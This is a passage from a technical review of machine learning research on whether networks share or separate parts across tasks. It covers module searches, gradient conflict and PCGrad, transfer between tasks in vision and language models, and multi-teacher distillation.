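Softplus and tanh each turn a unit's summed input into its activation. Softplus activations are never negative and stay near zero for strongly negative inputs, while tanh activations range from −1 to 1. Modules were visible in single units in the softplus networks, while in the tanh networks even a trained search for the best assignment of whole units to tasks reached only 0.08. A clear separation did appear in the tanh networks after rotation.

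Saha and colleagues also applied their method to image and language models. In one image model, they separated content from artistic style. Images close together in the style subspace shared a style 16 times as often as images close together in the content subspace. When the search had to assign whole neurons, the ratio was 1.1. This evidence is weaker than that from the recurrent networks, because the researchers measured which images or sentences lay close together and did not remove anything from the models.

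A network can contain information that it does not depend on. In the motion and colour networks, the researchers could predict the strength of the motion or colour signal fairly well from a single direction, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

### Whether a free search could find modules anywhere

In the tanh networks, giving the search more freedom produced higher scores, so a search with enough freedom might always succeed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map of unlimited complexity will match any network to any algorithm. These maps translate a network's internal states into the variables of a proposed algorithm. A map passes the test if replacing part of the state with its value from another input changes the output as the algorithm predicts.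 In their experiments, non-linear maps scored 100% on the name task in language models with random, untrained weights. Those models could not do the task, so the structure came from the map.

The proof does not apply to linear maps, but a linear search can still give misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that changing an activation along one direction can switch on a normally dormant pathway. The direction then appears to carry information that the network does not use it to represent.

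Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, identify a related problem with directions trained to change the output. In a small Qwen model completing film reviews, patching one such direction moved the output three times as far as patching the entire state. The effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole, so if the whole has an effect of 1 and one part has an effect of 3, the rest must contribute about −2. A search that rewards large effects favours such parts. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole state removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend patching the whole state as a check, because it involves no training.

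Saha and colleagues trained their maps to capture each task's answers, not to maximize the damage from ablation, but some of their choices still favoured high scores. During training they kept the version of the map that did best on an approximation to the dissociation score, and 0.47 was the best result among the settings they tried. They also started the general linear search from the result of the rotation search, which helps explain why allowing general linear maps rarely lowered the score.

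The controls nevertheless make it unlikely that the modules are an artefact. In the ten motion and colour networks, the trained maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Reporting the stronger of two stimuli requires much the same computation with or without a delay between them, and the search found little or no separation between these two tasks, as it should. The best score was 0.05 in softplus networks and zero in tanh networks. An untrained network would be another useful control, given what Sutter and colleagues found with less restricted maps.

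The motion and colour networks also had a substantial common part. Removing what the search had assigned to neither task cut accuracy to about 72% on both tasks. One hidden state can therefore contain both separate subspaces and a part that both tasks use.

Whether two tasks share computation depends on the level at which they are compared. For the argument about learned optimizers, the relevant level is the one at which training a part for one task also improves it for another, because M counts the things that the base optimizer has to tune separately. Overlapping circuits are not enough to show that this happens. For example, training head 10.2 to copy digits better might not affect its performance on web addresses, or might make it worse.

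## Conflict between the gradients of different tasks

Comparing the gradients of two tasks shows whether a single training step that improves a network on one task would also improve it on the other. Researchers have mostly studied conflict between gradients because it is a popular explanation for a practical problem called negative transfer, which occurs when a network trained on several tasks does worse at one of them than it would if trained on that task alone.

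### What a step on one task does to another

Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of the losses on tasks A and B. A training step on task B changes the parameters by −ηg_B. Over a short distance, the loss on task A changes by its slope times the change in the parameters:

ΔL_A ≈ g_A · (−ηg_B) = −η g_A · g_B

The inner product g_A · g_B multiplies the matching entries of the two gradients and adds up the results. If it is positive, the step on B also lowers the loss on A. If it is negative, the step raises the loss on A, and the gradients conflict. Dividing the inner product by the product of the gradients' lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same direction).

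Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 0) for task 1 and g₂ = (−0.5, 1) for task 2. Their inner product is −0.5, so with η = 0.1 a step on task 2 alone raises the loss on task 1 by about 0.05. But a joint step uses the sum of the gradients, (0.5, 1), which has a positive inner product with both g₁ (0.5) and g₂ (0.75), so it lowers both losses even though the gradients conflict.

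For this reason, *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) argued that conflicting gradient directions are not harmful on their own. It expected harm when the gradients also differ greatly in size and the curvature is high. If g₂ were ten times as long, the sum would be (−4, 10), and the joint step would make task 1 worse. High curvature means that the slopes change quickly along the step. If a loss curves upward, a step improves the favoured task by less than its slope predicts and harms the other by more. *Model Merging* (2026) proves that joint training exactly matches training on each task separately and adding up the changes for one step on the full dataset, after which curvature terms make the two diverge.

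### Gradient surgery and the dispute over its value

Yu and colleagues proposed a method called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), which removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / |g₂|²) g₂

In the example, |g₂|² = 1.25, so g₁′ = (1, 0) + 0.4 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.8, 0.4). The same operation on g₂ gives (0, 1). Each new gradient is perpendicular to the other task's original gradient, and PCGrad updates the network with their sum, (0.8, 1.4). If the gradients do not conflict, PCGrad does not change them.

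Yu and colleagues used PCGrad to train one network on 10 simulated robot-arm tasks and another on 50. The first learned all 10 tasks, and the second learned about 70% of its 50. With ordinary joint training, the networks learned fewer than half of the tasks in each set. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples for the 10 tasks and 15 million more for the 50.

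Two studies in 2022 challenged results of this kind. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared PCGrad and several competing methods with simply adding up the losses. When the plain sum was combined with standard techniques such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, none of the special methods consistently beat it on image or robot tasks. The paper suggests that the special methods help partly by reducing overfitting.

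In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained networks to translate English into French and Chinese. As they varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%, the losses traced a trade-off curve between the two languages. PCGrad and the other special methods only reached points on this curve. Deeper networks improved the whole curve, which suggests that some of the interference came from competition for limited capacity. Many reported gains on standard benchmarks also disappeared once the researchers tuned the ordinary method properly. Results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search over learning rates as across random seeds at the best setting, so an under-tuned baseline could easily make a new method look better.

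The algebra of PCGrad helps explain these results. With two tasks, surgery always produces a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the example, (0.8, 1.4) equals 1.5g₁ + 1.4g₂. Surgery differs from fixed weighting only in that the weights can change from step to step, and Xin and colleagues found that they hardly changed in most of their runs. If the gradients are almost perpendicular, both weights are close to 1 and surgery barely changes the sum of the gradients. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) derives a similar result and reports only marginal gains from surgery.

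The objection has held up fairly well, although researchers still disagree. *AutoScale* (2025) cites many studies in which weighted sums matched or beat the special methods, and treats finding good weights with little computation as the main open problem. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) says that methods based only on losses often do worse than methods based on gradients. But the loss-based methods it describes choose their weights automatically, whereas Xin and colleagues searched for good ones. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) says that reweighting is powerless against gradients more than 90 degrees apart. That is too strong, since the gradients in the example are about 117 degrees apart and a plain sum still improves both tasks. The paper also ran the competing methods at their default settings, which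 leaves it open to the criticism that Xin and colleagues made of earlier work.

Better training would not, in any case, prove that conflict causes negative transfer. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) varied which tasks they trained together and measured the conflict. More conflict was associated with slower or less stable progress on the training data, but had little or no correlation with accuracy on new data. The other tasks' benefit or harm appeared within a few epochs (passes through the data), as a difference in test accuracy between networks with the same training loss. This pattern would not appear if conflict had made a network stop learning too early.

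### Unequal gradients in language models

In language models, the gradients of different tasks can differ greatly in size. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, used reinforcement learning to train models on several tasks at once, drawing examples from each with equal probability. In a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the gradient for writing code was up to about 3.9 times as long as the gradient for competition mathematics (15 times in squared length). Among three sets of mathematics problems, the gradient for basic arithmetic was up to about 5.7 times as long as the gradients for the harder sets (33 times in squared length).

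The tasks with the largest gradients did not have the most left to learn. Code had one of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic gained the least in the second half of training. Drawing more examples from tasks with large gradients lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons. Differences in reward or in the length of questions and answers did not explain the imbalance either. The imbalance matters for training because a few tasks can dominate the updates, but it isn't evidence about whether tasks share computation, since a task can have a large gradient whether or not any other task uses the same parameters.

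### Why supervised fine-tuning conflicts more than reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how much tasks interfere. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics, science, logic and coding, one after another. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 31% to 9% with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, but rose to 43% with reinforcement learning. The change in the parameters had an average length of about 7.4 under supervised fine-tuning and 0.03 under reinforcement learning. The cosine between the changes for different tasks was around 0.1 or more in magnitude under supervised fine-tuning and around 0.00001 under reinforcement learning.

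Their explanation starts from the gradient of an answer's log-probability, which points in the direction that makes the answer more likely. Supervised fine-tuning follows this whole gradient for each example answer. In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method they analysed, the model writes a group of answers to the same question. Each answer's gradient is weighted by its "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Because the advantages add up to zero, anything the gradients have in common cancels out.

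Suppose a group has one correct answer with gradient s + d and one wrong answer with gradient s − d. Their advantages are +1 and −1, so the average weighted gradient is ½[(s + d) − (s − d)] = d. The shared part s cancels, and d is usually small because the same model generated both answers and they tend to be alike.

Zhu and colleagues use this to derive upper limits on the expected inner product between the gradients of tasks i and j. For supervised fine-tuning the limit is M_i × M_j, where M is the typical length of a whole gradient. For reinforcement learning it is V_i × V_j, where V is the typical size of the differences within a group. They measured M at about 7.1 and V at about 0.01.

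These limits explain why reinforcement learning does little damage per step, but they apply to the inner product and not to the cosine, so short gradients can still point in opposite directions. A tiny cosine is normal in a large network because two random directions in a space of a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003. The near-perpendicular changes therefore show that the tasks did not change the parameters in related directions, but they do not show that each task used separate parts of the network.

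The direction of a parameter change does matter when the change is large. In *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) moved the parameters of models fine-tuned on one task towards those of a model trained on another. This made the models trained by supervised fine-tuning noticeably worse, whereas random changes of the same size had little effect on them. Neither kind of change had much effect on models trained by reinforcement learning.

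Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate copy of their model on each task with reinforcement learning and added all the changes to the original. Leaving out one task's change lowered that task's score by 7.1 points on average, while the other tasks gained 0.6. The changes were therefore largely separable. But the model could already solve 82% of the mathematics problems before this training, so the result applies only to what reinforcement learning added. The underlying abilities could still share most of their parts.

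### Conflicts that differ between modules

Other experiments found frequent conflict under reinforcement learning. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained Llama and Qwen models on math and open-ended chat together. The frequency and strength of the conflict between the math and chat gradients varied considerably from one attention or MLP block to another. A single cosine similarity between the two gradients, computed over the whole model, averages over these differences.

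Cai and colleagues therefore applied PCGrad to each block separately. The average score across their benchmarks rose from 25.9 with ordinary mixing to 30.2 for Llama, and from 40.4 to 44.9 for Qwen. Applying PCGrad to the whole model at once gave 30.1 and 44.2, so most of the gain didn't require separate treatment of the blocks. Separate treatment made more difference when they added instruction following as a third task for Llama. The average was then 32.6 with PCGrad by block, 30.3 with PCGrad on the whole model and 27.3 with ordinary mixing. They tried several proportions of Math and Chat data on Qwen but took most other settings from earlier work, so better tuning of ordinary mixing might close some of its gap with PCGrad.

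### Damage without overall conflict

In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) examined a case where tasks interfered even though their whole-model gradients were nearly perpendicular. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order.

| Stage just completed | Math score | Code score |
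|---|---|---|
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 |
| Creative writing | 57.66 | 50.47 |

The mathematics score fell by almost nine points after the mathematics training stage, while the code score barely changed. Yet in a separate run that trained all four domains together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero throughout. Within individual blocks, some gradients consistently conflicted and others consistently agreed, but these cosines were also small.

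The researchers then compared the neurons that training had changed with the neurons the model used. They trained a separate copy of the model on each domain and took the 10% of MLP neurons in each layer that had changed most. The Jaccard overlap between any two domains was below 0.19 on average, while two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05. For the 10% of neurons that were most active on each domain, the overlap between mathematics and question answering was 0.515, while creative writing overlapped with the other domains by only 0.263 to 0.296. Training on question answering can therefore alter neurons that mathematics depends on, even if training on mathematics changed those neurons little.

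Where training on two domains had changed the same neurons, the direction of the changes was consistent with whether training on one domain had helped or harmed the other. Changes for code and mathematics were mostly in the same direction, and training on code had raised the mathematics score. Changes for mathematics and question answering were in opposing directions in layers 3 to 6 but in similar directions in layers 14 to 21, so the conflict and the agreement would partly cancel in an average over the whole network.

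Curvature provides another reason why the gradient can miss the damage. If later training moves the parameters by δ, the loss on mathematics changes by

ΔL = g · δ + ½ δᵀH̄δ

where g is the gradient of the mathematics loss before the move and H̄ is its average curvature along the way. After successful training on mathematics, g should be small, so the second term can dominate. For example, the loss 50x² + ½y² has a gradient of zero at its minimum, (0, 0). Moving x by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, but moving y by the same distance raises it by only 0.005. The gradient at the minimum does not distinguish the harmful move from the nearly harmless one.

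Curvature can also explain why the damage depended on the order of training. When question answering came first and mathematics second, the question-answering score fell only from 63.31 to 63.00. At any one point, g_A · g_B equals g_B · g_A, so first-order conflict alone would cause equal harm in both directions. But the two losses can have different curvature, which can make the harm unequal.

Ding and colleagues tested this account by undoing part of the training. They chose 1.3% of the MLP neurons, favouring those that both domains used, that changed a lot during question-answering training, and that the two domains pushed in opposite directions. Restoring these neurons to their values before the question-answering stage recovered 20.4% of the lost mathematics performance and lowered the question-answering score by 0.06 points. Restoring the same number of random neurons made mathematics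 performance slightly worse. Restoring a larger selection, 9.8% of the units, including some in attention, recovered 57.4%.

A different way of choosing neurons, ranking them only by how active they were in both domains, also recovered 20.4%, as long as the number chosen in each layer stayed the same. The evidence on curvature is incomplete because the researchers did not measure the average along the whole path, which the equation requires. Before the question-answering stage, the curvature of the mathematics loss along the direction of the larger selection was 4.5 to 7.4 times that along comparable random directions, but by the end of the stage it had become negative.

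Training for another 135 steps on mathematics raised the mathematics score from 57.66 to 66.04, almost its earlier peak, while scores in the other domains changed by less than a point. This suggests that later training had disturbed the computations the model used for mathematics without destroying them, though the fast recovery is not strong evidence because the original mathematics stage took only 180 steps. Each result also comes from a single training run. The pattern was much weaker in a Phi model, where the mathematics score fell from 48.14 to 47.56 and recovered to 48.76.

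### From gradients to the organization of the network

If the inner product of two tasks' gradients is non-zero, at least one parameter affects both tasks. Conflict, where the inner product is negative, is therefore evidence of sharing. But conflict violates the amended model of learned optimization's assumption that the same tuning of a reused part suits every task. Whether the network later splits such a part into two specialists depends on the rest of training.

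The inner product of two tasks' gradients can be zero whether or not the tasks share parameters. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each task depends on its own parameter, at least locally. If they are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both tasks depend on both parameters, but their agreement on the first cancels their conflict on the second. Gradients also show only what training would change next. If a part of the network that makes comparisons already worked perfectly for subtraction and sorting, it would contribute nothing to either task's gradient, even though both tasks relied on it.

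In Ding and colleagues' study, tuning for each domain mostly changed different neurons among those the domain used, but the neurons used by the reasoning domains overlapped much more. The number of separately tuned parts could therefore grow faster with the number of domains than the number of parts in use, although four domains are too few to estimate either rate.

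## When training on one task helps or harms another

Comparing gradients predicts the effect of a single small training step, while transfer experiments test whether a network finishes a whole training run better or worse at a task because it also trained on others. An improvement is called positive transfer, and a decline is called negative transfer. Positive transfer is relevant to how many parts the network learned separately, because it suggests that training on one task improved something another task uses.

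### Choosing a baseline

Transfer is positive or negative only in comparison with an independent network, trained on the one task alone, which can match the joint network in several ways:

- **Same data.** The independent network sees as many examples of its task as the joint network does. The joint network then trains on more examples in total.
- **Same compute.** Both training runs cost the same, so the joint network sees fewer examples of each task.
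- **Same parameter count.** Either each independent network is as large as the joint network, or all the independent networks together are.

The choice can reverse the conclusion about whether joint training helps or harms. In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019) trained image networks on every combination of five tasks: labelling objects, estimating depth, estimating which way surfaces face, finding keypoints and finding edges. They measured a network's size by the number of operations it needs to process an image. The table shows the average change in total loss from joint training in their smaller network. Positive numbers mean that joint training did better.

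| Tasks trained jointly | Against full-size networks, one per task | Against smaller networks with the same total size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −7.56% | −1.15% |
| 3 | −7.23% | +4.23% |
| 4 | −10.69% | +4.86% |
| 5 | −19.00% | +0.34% |

A network trained on four tasks did worse than four single-task networks of its own size, but better than four single-task networks a quarter of its size. The second comparison is more informative about sharing, because a joint network could simply consist of four quarter-size networks side by side. Doing better than that suggests that the tasks have something useful in common, although the improvement could also come from using more of the joint network's capacity for the harder tasks.

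### Causes of negative transfer

Training on one task may harm another because the network has too little capacity for both. If so, a larger network should reduce the harm, as it did for Standley and colleagues. When they trained their smaller network on edge detection and object labelling together, edge detection was 35% worse than in a half-size network trained on edge detection alone. In a network with about four times as many parameters, the same pairing made edge detection 28% better.

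Negative transfer can also come from poor optimization, where the network is large enough but training fails to find good parameters, perhaps because one task dominates the updates. This can be tested by changing the training without changing the network. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) describes a method that updates a shared network on groups of tasks in turn, rather than on all tasks at once. This substantially improved performance, so network size could not have been the whole problem.

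Finally, two tasks may require different outputs for inputs that the network cannot tell apart. If one dataset rewards one-sentence answers and another rewards long answers to the same questions, the network cannot satisfy both, however large it is or however long it trains. An instruction specifying the length would remove the conflict. This kind of conflict is rare when the input identifies the task, or when each task has its own output, as in the image networks.

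Tasks can still be incompatible in a looser sense, if the features that suit one don't help with the other. The harm then also depends on capacity. In *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, Khan (2026) attributes negative transfer to limited shared capacity and too little overlap between tasks. In Khan's experiments, sharing a small set of added weights within groups of related tasks worked better than sharing them within random groups of the same size.

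### Grouping vision tasks

Standley and colleagues found that how similar two tasks were was a poor guide to whether to train them together. In the smaller network, depth and surface direction, which both describe three-dimensional shape, made each other slightly worse on average, while surface direction and edges made each other about 4% better. Across all their experiments, adding surface direction improved the other task in 15 of 16 pairings, although surface direction itself usually got worse. A pairing's effect in the smaller network also did not predict its effect in the larger one (the correlation was 0.08).

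Standley and colleagues found that pairing tasks in their larger network produced an average gain of 13.5% with all the data, but 2.6% with a twentieth of it. Caruana's account of multi-task training suggests the opposite pattern, in which tasks should help each other most when data is scarce. However, Standley and colleagues did not search for good training settings, and a few very large gains, such as 89% for keypoints, may partly reflect single-task networks that trained badly.

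They also searched for the best way to divide the tasks among several networks. In the small-network experiments, a well-chosen set of networks beat five full-size single-task networks while using half as much total compute. *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) reports a similar result for five tasks on the same image collection. The total loss was 0.594 for one network trained on all five tasks, 0.535 for five separate networks and 0.529 for two networks trained on well-chosen groups of tasks, though each figure comes from a single run.

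In these results, some tasks benefit from training together and others do not, which is more consistent with tasks reusing some parts of the network than with their sharing all of it or none of it. But which tasks benefit depends on the size of the network and the amount of data, so a table showing which pairs of tasks help each other does not reveal a fixed set of parts that the tasks need.

### Joint and separate reinforcement learning

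*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) reports a similar comparison for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 14 million examples from many domains. They then trained copies of it by reinforcement learning, using rewards from automatic checks. Five copies were trained for 400 steps each, one each on mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. Another copy was trained on all five datasets together for 1,000 steps. The researchers also combined the five specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate its teachers.

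| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Specialist in that domain | Distilled from the specialists | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 56.04 | 77.66 | 80.57 | 81.20 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 51.30 | 70.42 | 74.48 | 73.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 65.00 | 63.31 | 63.21 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 52.00 | 58.86 | 58.86 | 56.57 |
| HLE (expert questions) | 5.75 | 6.26 | 7.25 | 7.18 |
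| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 53.79 | 55.18 | 53.62 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79.48 | 90.94 | 93.90 | 93.53 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 38.44 | 59.52 | 59.18 | 61.22 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 59.14 | 61.37 | 60.74 |

The jointly trained model averaged 61.2 and the distilled model 61.6. Joint training took about 10,050 GPU hours, 58.3% of the 17,230 hours needed to train and distill the specialists. When the researchers trained the specialists for only 200 steps each, so that their total matched the 1,000 steps of joint training, the merged model averaged 57.0.

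On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the joint model beat the mathematics specialist even though it saw less mathematics. About a quarter of the mixed dataset was mathematics, so the joint model's 1,000 training steps contained roughly as many mathematics problems as 250 of the specialist's 400 steps. This is positive transfer relative to the amount of mathematics data. It is unknown whether the joint model would also beat a specialist trained with the same compute, because joint training took more than twice as many GPU hours as the specialist's training, and the researchers did not train a mathematics specialist for that long.

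Specialist models, each trained on one domain, provide more direct evidence that training on one task can help another. Training on instruction following alone raised the AIME 2024 mathematics score from 56.0 to 67.8, and training on science alone raised it to 64.7. Training on mathematics alone raised the GPQA science score to 58.5, more than science training did.

Coding was an exception, because the joint model scored about two points below the coding specialist on both coding tests. Transfer also seemed to occur only from coding to mathematics. A model made by merging the two specialists' weights scored higher than the mathematics specialist on AIME 2024 (80.3 against 77.7) but lower than the coding specialist on LiveCodeBench v5 (60.4 against 65.0).

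Averages can also hide harm within a domain. On AIME 2025, the joint model's accuracy was 21 to 50 percentage points higher than the mathematics specialist's on four of the 30 problems, but more than 20 points lower on two others.

Tool use showed a different pattern. Training on any one of the other four domains alone changed the tool-use score by no more than about 0.6 points, yet both the joint model and the distilled model beat the tool-use specialist. The paper's explanation is that the other domains contain no tool calls or exchanges with an environment, so what the model learns from them helps with tool use only when it is also learning to use tools. A reused part of the network could behave this way, since better reasoning would not help until something connected it to tool calls. However, the advantage was only about two points on a test run only once.

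After joint training, the model was also worse at judging its own reasoning, which the nine tests did not measure. The researchers showed each model its reasoning without the final answer and asked whether it was good enough to support a correct answer. The average score was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 81.0 for the distilled model and 58.1 for the joint model. The researchers interpret the drop as interference between domains, but it could also result from longer training, since the joint model trained for 1,000 steps and each specialist for 400.

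### DeepSeek-V4 and on-policy distillation

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a family of models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters, the Chinese company DeepSeek entirely replaced the mixed-task reinforcement learning stage of its earlier process with distillation. It first trained a separate specialist for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, tool use or instruction following, by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then used more than ten of these specialists as teachers for a single student model.

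The method, called on-policy distillation, repeats four steps:

1. The student receives a prompt from one domain, such as a mathematics problem, and writes its own answer.
2. The specialist for that domain reads the answer and calculates, at each position, how probable it finds every possible next token.
3. A loss measures how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the student to reduce this loss, and the student goes on to write new answers.

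The loss at each position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the student to the teacher:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)]

Here p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose there are only two tokens, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the student gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With several teachers, the total loss is a weighted sum of the divergences from each.

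"On-policy" means the student trains on its own answers. A student that only imitates a teacher's answers may not learn how to continue after a mistake the teacher would not have made. Distillation also gives feedback on every token, whereas reinforcement learning typically gives one reward for a whole answer.

Other developers use the same approach. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) described it before DeepSeek's report, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into one model.

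DeepSeek's report says that distillation avoids the loss of performance that often occurs with joint reinforcement learning. Controlled comparisons in smaller models give this claim limited support. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) found that joint reinforcement learning of an 8-billion-parameter model recovered 100% to 102% of the specialists' gains, slightly more than distillation. When fine-tuning on the specialists' answers was well tuned, on-policy distillation was no more accurate and took 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours.

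Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, compared joint reinforcement learning, distillation and merging the specialists' weights. The methods' average scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but the gaps were larger in individual domains. On IFBench, their 4-billion-parameter specialist scored 49.0, the distilled model 47.3 and the jointly trained model 39.8. On mathematics, joint training of an 8-billion-parameter model beat both the specialist and the distilled model. Distillation doesn't reward correct answers, so it does little to make a student better than its teachers. However, the student is also less likely to lose the teachers' skills in domains that don't benefit from training on the others.

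### How much of the problem is training

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) found a case where combining domains caused a large drop in performance, and traced most of it to optimization. They distilled specialists in mathematics, coding and instruction following into one student with 3 billion parameters. Ordinary distillation closed 35.6% of the gap between the student's starting score and the specialists' scores on their own domains, and joint reinforcement learning closed 49.3%. Three separate students, each distilled from one specialist, closed 88.0%.

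The teachers' probabilities for a token differed by more than a factor of about 2.7 for only 0.62% of tokens, and leaving the tokens with the largest differences out of training made the student worse. The main problem was the difference in answer length between domains. Instruction following made up 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens in the loss, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, compared with about 10,500 in the other domains. Gao and colleagues gave the domains equal weight, then shifted weight towards the domain where the student was furthest from the teacher, and kept the feedback up to date as the student changed. The single student then reached 83.4%, nearly matching the three separate students.

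The new training method used the same network, prompts and teachers, so the part of the loss it removed cannot be explained by a lack of capacity or incompatible demands. The researchers did not rebalance joint reinforcement learning in the same way, so the experiment does not show that distillation is inherently better. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) instead treats conflicting updates from different teachers as a central challenge, based on experiments in mathematics, medicine and code. Both accounts can be true, because teachers that agree about most tokens can still push shared parameters in opposing directions.

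A student's performance also depends on the choice of teacher. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIN4MERGE*, compared two teachers for operating mobile apps, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning. The teachers had similar success rates (22.8% and 23.4%), but their students reached 19.9% and 24.2%, respectively. The reinforcement-learning teacher's parameters had changed less from the starting point shared by the teachers and students, which may have made it easier to imitate.

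### What distilled students fail to learn

A student model can match its teachers on the tasks it was trained on and still get worse at others. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distilled mathematical ability into an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. The resulting students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests close to the training data, but scored 2% to 16% below the original model on harder mathematics tests. Joint reinforcement learning caused a larger average drop on the harder tests. The drop from distillation disappeared with a stronger teacher and some more varied training problems, so narrow training data was probably part of the cause.

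Wang and colleagues also tested whether students could combine abilities learned from different teachers. One student improved on every test of coding and of reading long documents, but its score on questions about long pieces of code stayed at 44, while its two teachers scored 50 and 58. Across three such combinations, the students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. If the students had learned parts they could freely recombine, they should have done better. Joint reinforcement learning left a similar gap, so the difficulty isn't specific to distillation.

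### Why coexistence does not show sharing

If one student network can do what several specialists learned to do, one set of parameters can hold all their abilities. When joint training does worse than the specialists, the cause is then more likely to be difficulty in training the abilities together than in storing them together. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this most directly. In several of the other comparisons, joint training lost little performance overall, so there was no large gap to explain.

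The conclusion also applies only to what separate training added to an already capable model, as in Zhu and colleagues' experiments. When Wu, Yang and colleagues gave each model 32 attempts at each AIME problem, none of the combined models did better than the original one. Reinforcement learning had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve a wider range of problems. One network can hold several such small adjustments more easily than several complete abilities learned from scratch.

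A student model's success also doesn't show that its abilities share parts of the network. The distillation loss compares only output probabilities, so a student with a separate module for each domain could score as well as one that reuses parts across domains. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments, the networks that learned addition twice still gave correct answers. A model with more than a trillion parameters has plenty of room for such duplication.

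The changes in the weights are also inconclusive. In *To Mix or To Merge*, training on each domain changed about 30% of the weights, and the sets changed by any two domains had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 to 0.48, compared with 0.18 for random sets. But the overlap was almost the same for mathematics and coding as for mathematics and tool use, so it may reflect which weights reinforcement learning tends to change, whatever the task.

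Positive transfer is better evidence of sharing, because it shows that training in one domain can partly replace training in another. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that mathematics training improved science scores by about 5 points, nearly as much as science training did. Training in mathematics, science or coding generally improved performance in the other two, and the weight changes for instruction following and tool use were nearly perpendicular to those for the other domains. Some of the tuning for the three reasoning domains therefore seems to serve all of them, although they could share just a general tendency to reason for longer before answering.

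## When networks divide into modules without being told to

Transfer between domains suggests that tasks share something, but language models are too large for anyone to trace everything the tasks share. In small networks, researchers can record every unit, remove any group of units and retrain the network under hundreds of settings to find out when training produces shared parts and when it produces separate modules.

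### Evolved circuits

Some of the earliest results came from simulated evolution, in which a program makes random changes to a population of circuits and keeps the ones that score best. Kashtan and Alon reported in 2005 that modules can appear if the goal keeps changing but its sub-problems stay the same. Suppose a circuit must compute "(X xor Y) and (Z xor W)", where "xor" is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. If the goal then changes to "(X xor Y) or (Z xor W)", a circuit with a module for each xor only has to change the gate that joins them, while a circuit without these modules may have to change in many places. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) adds that goals that change in this way can make evolution much faster than a constant goal does.

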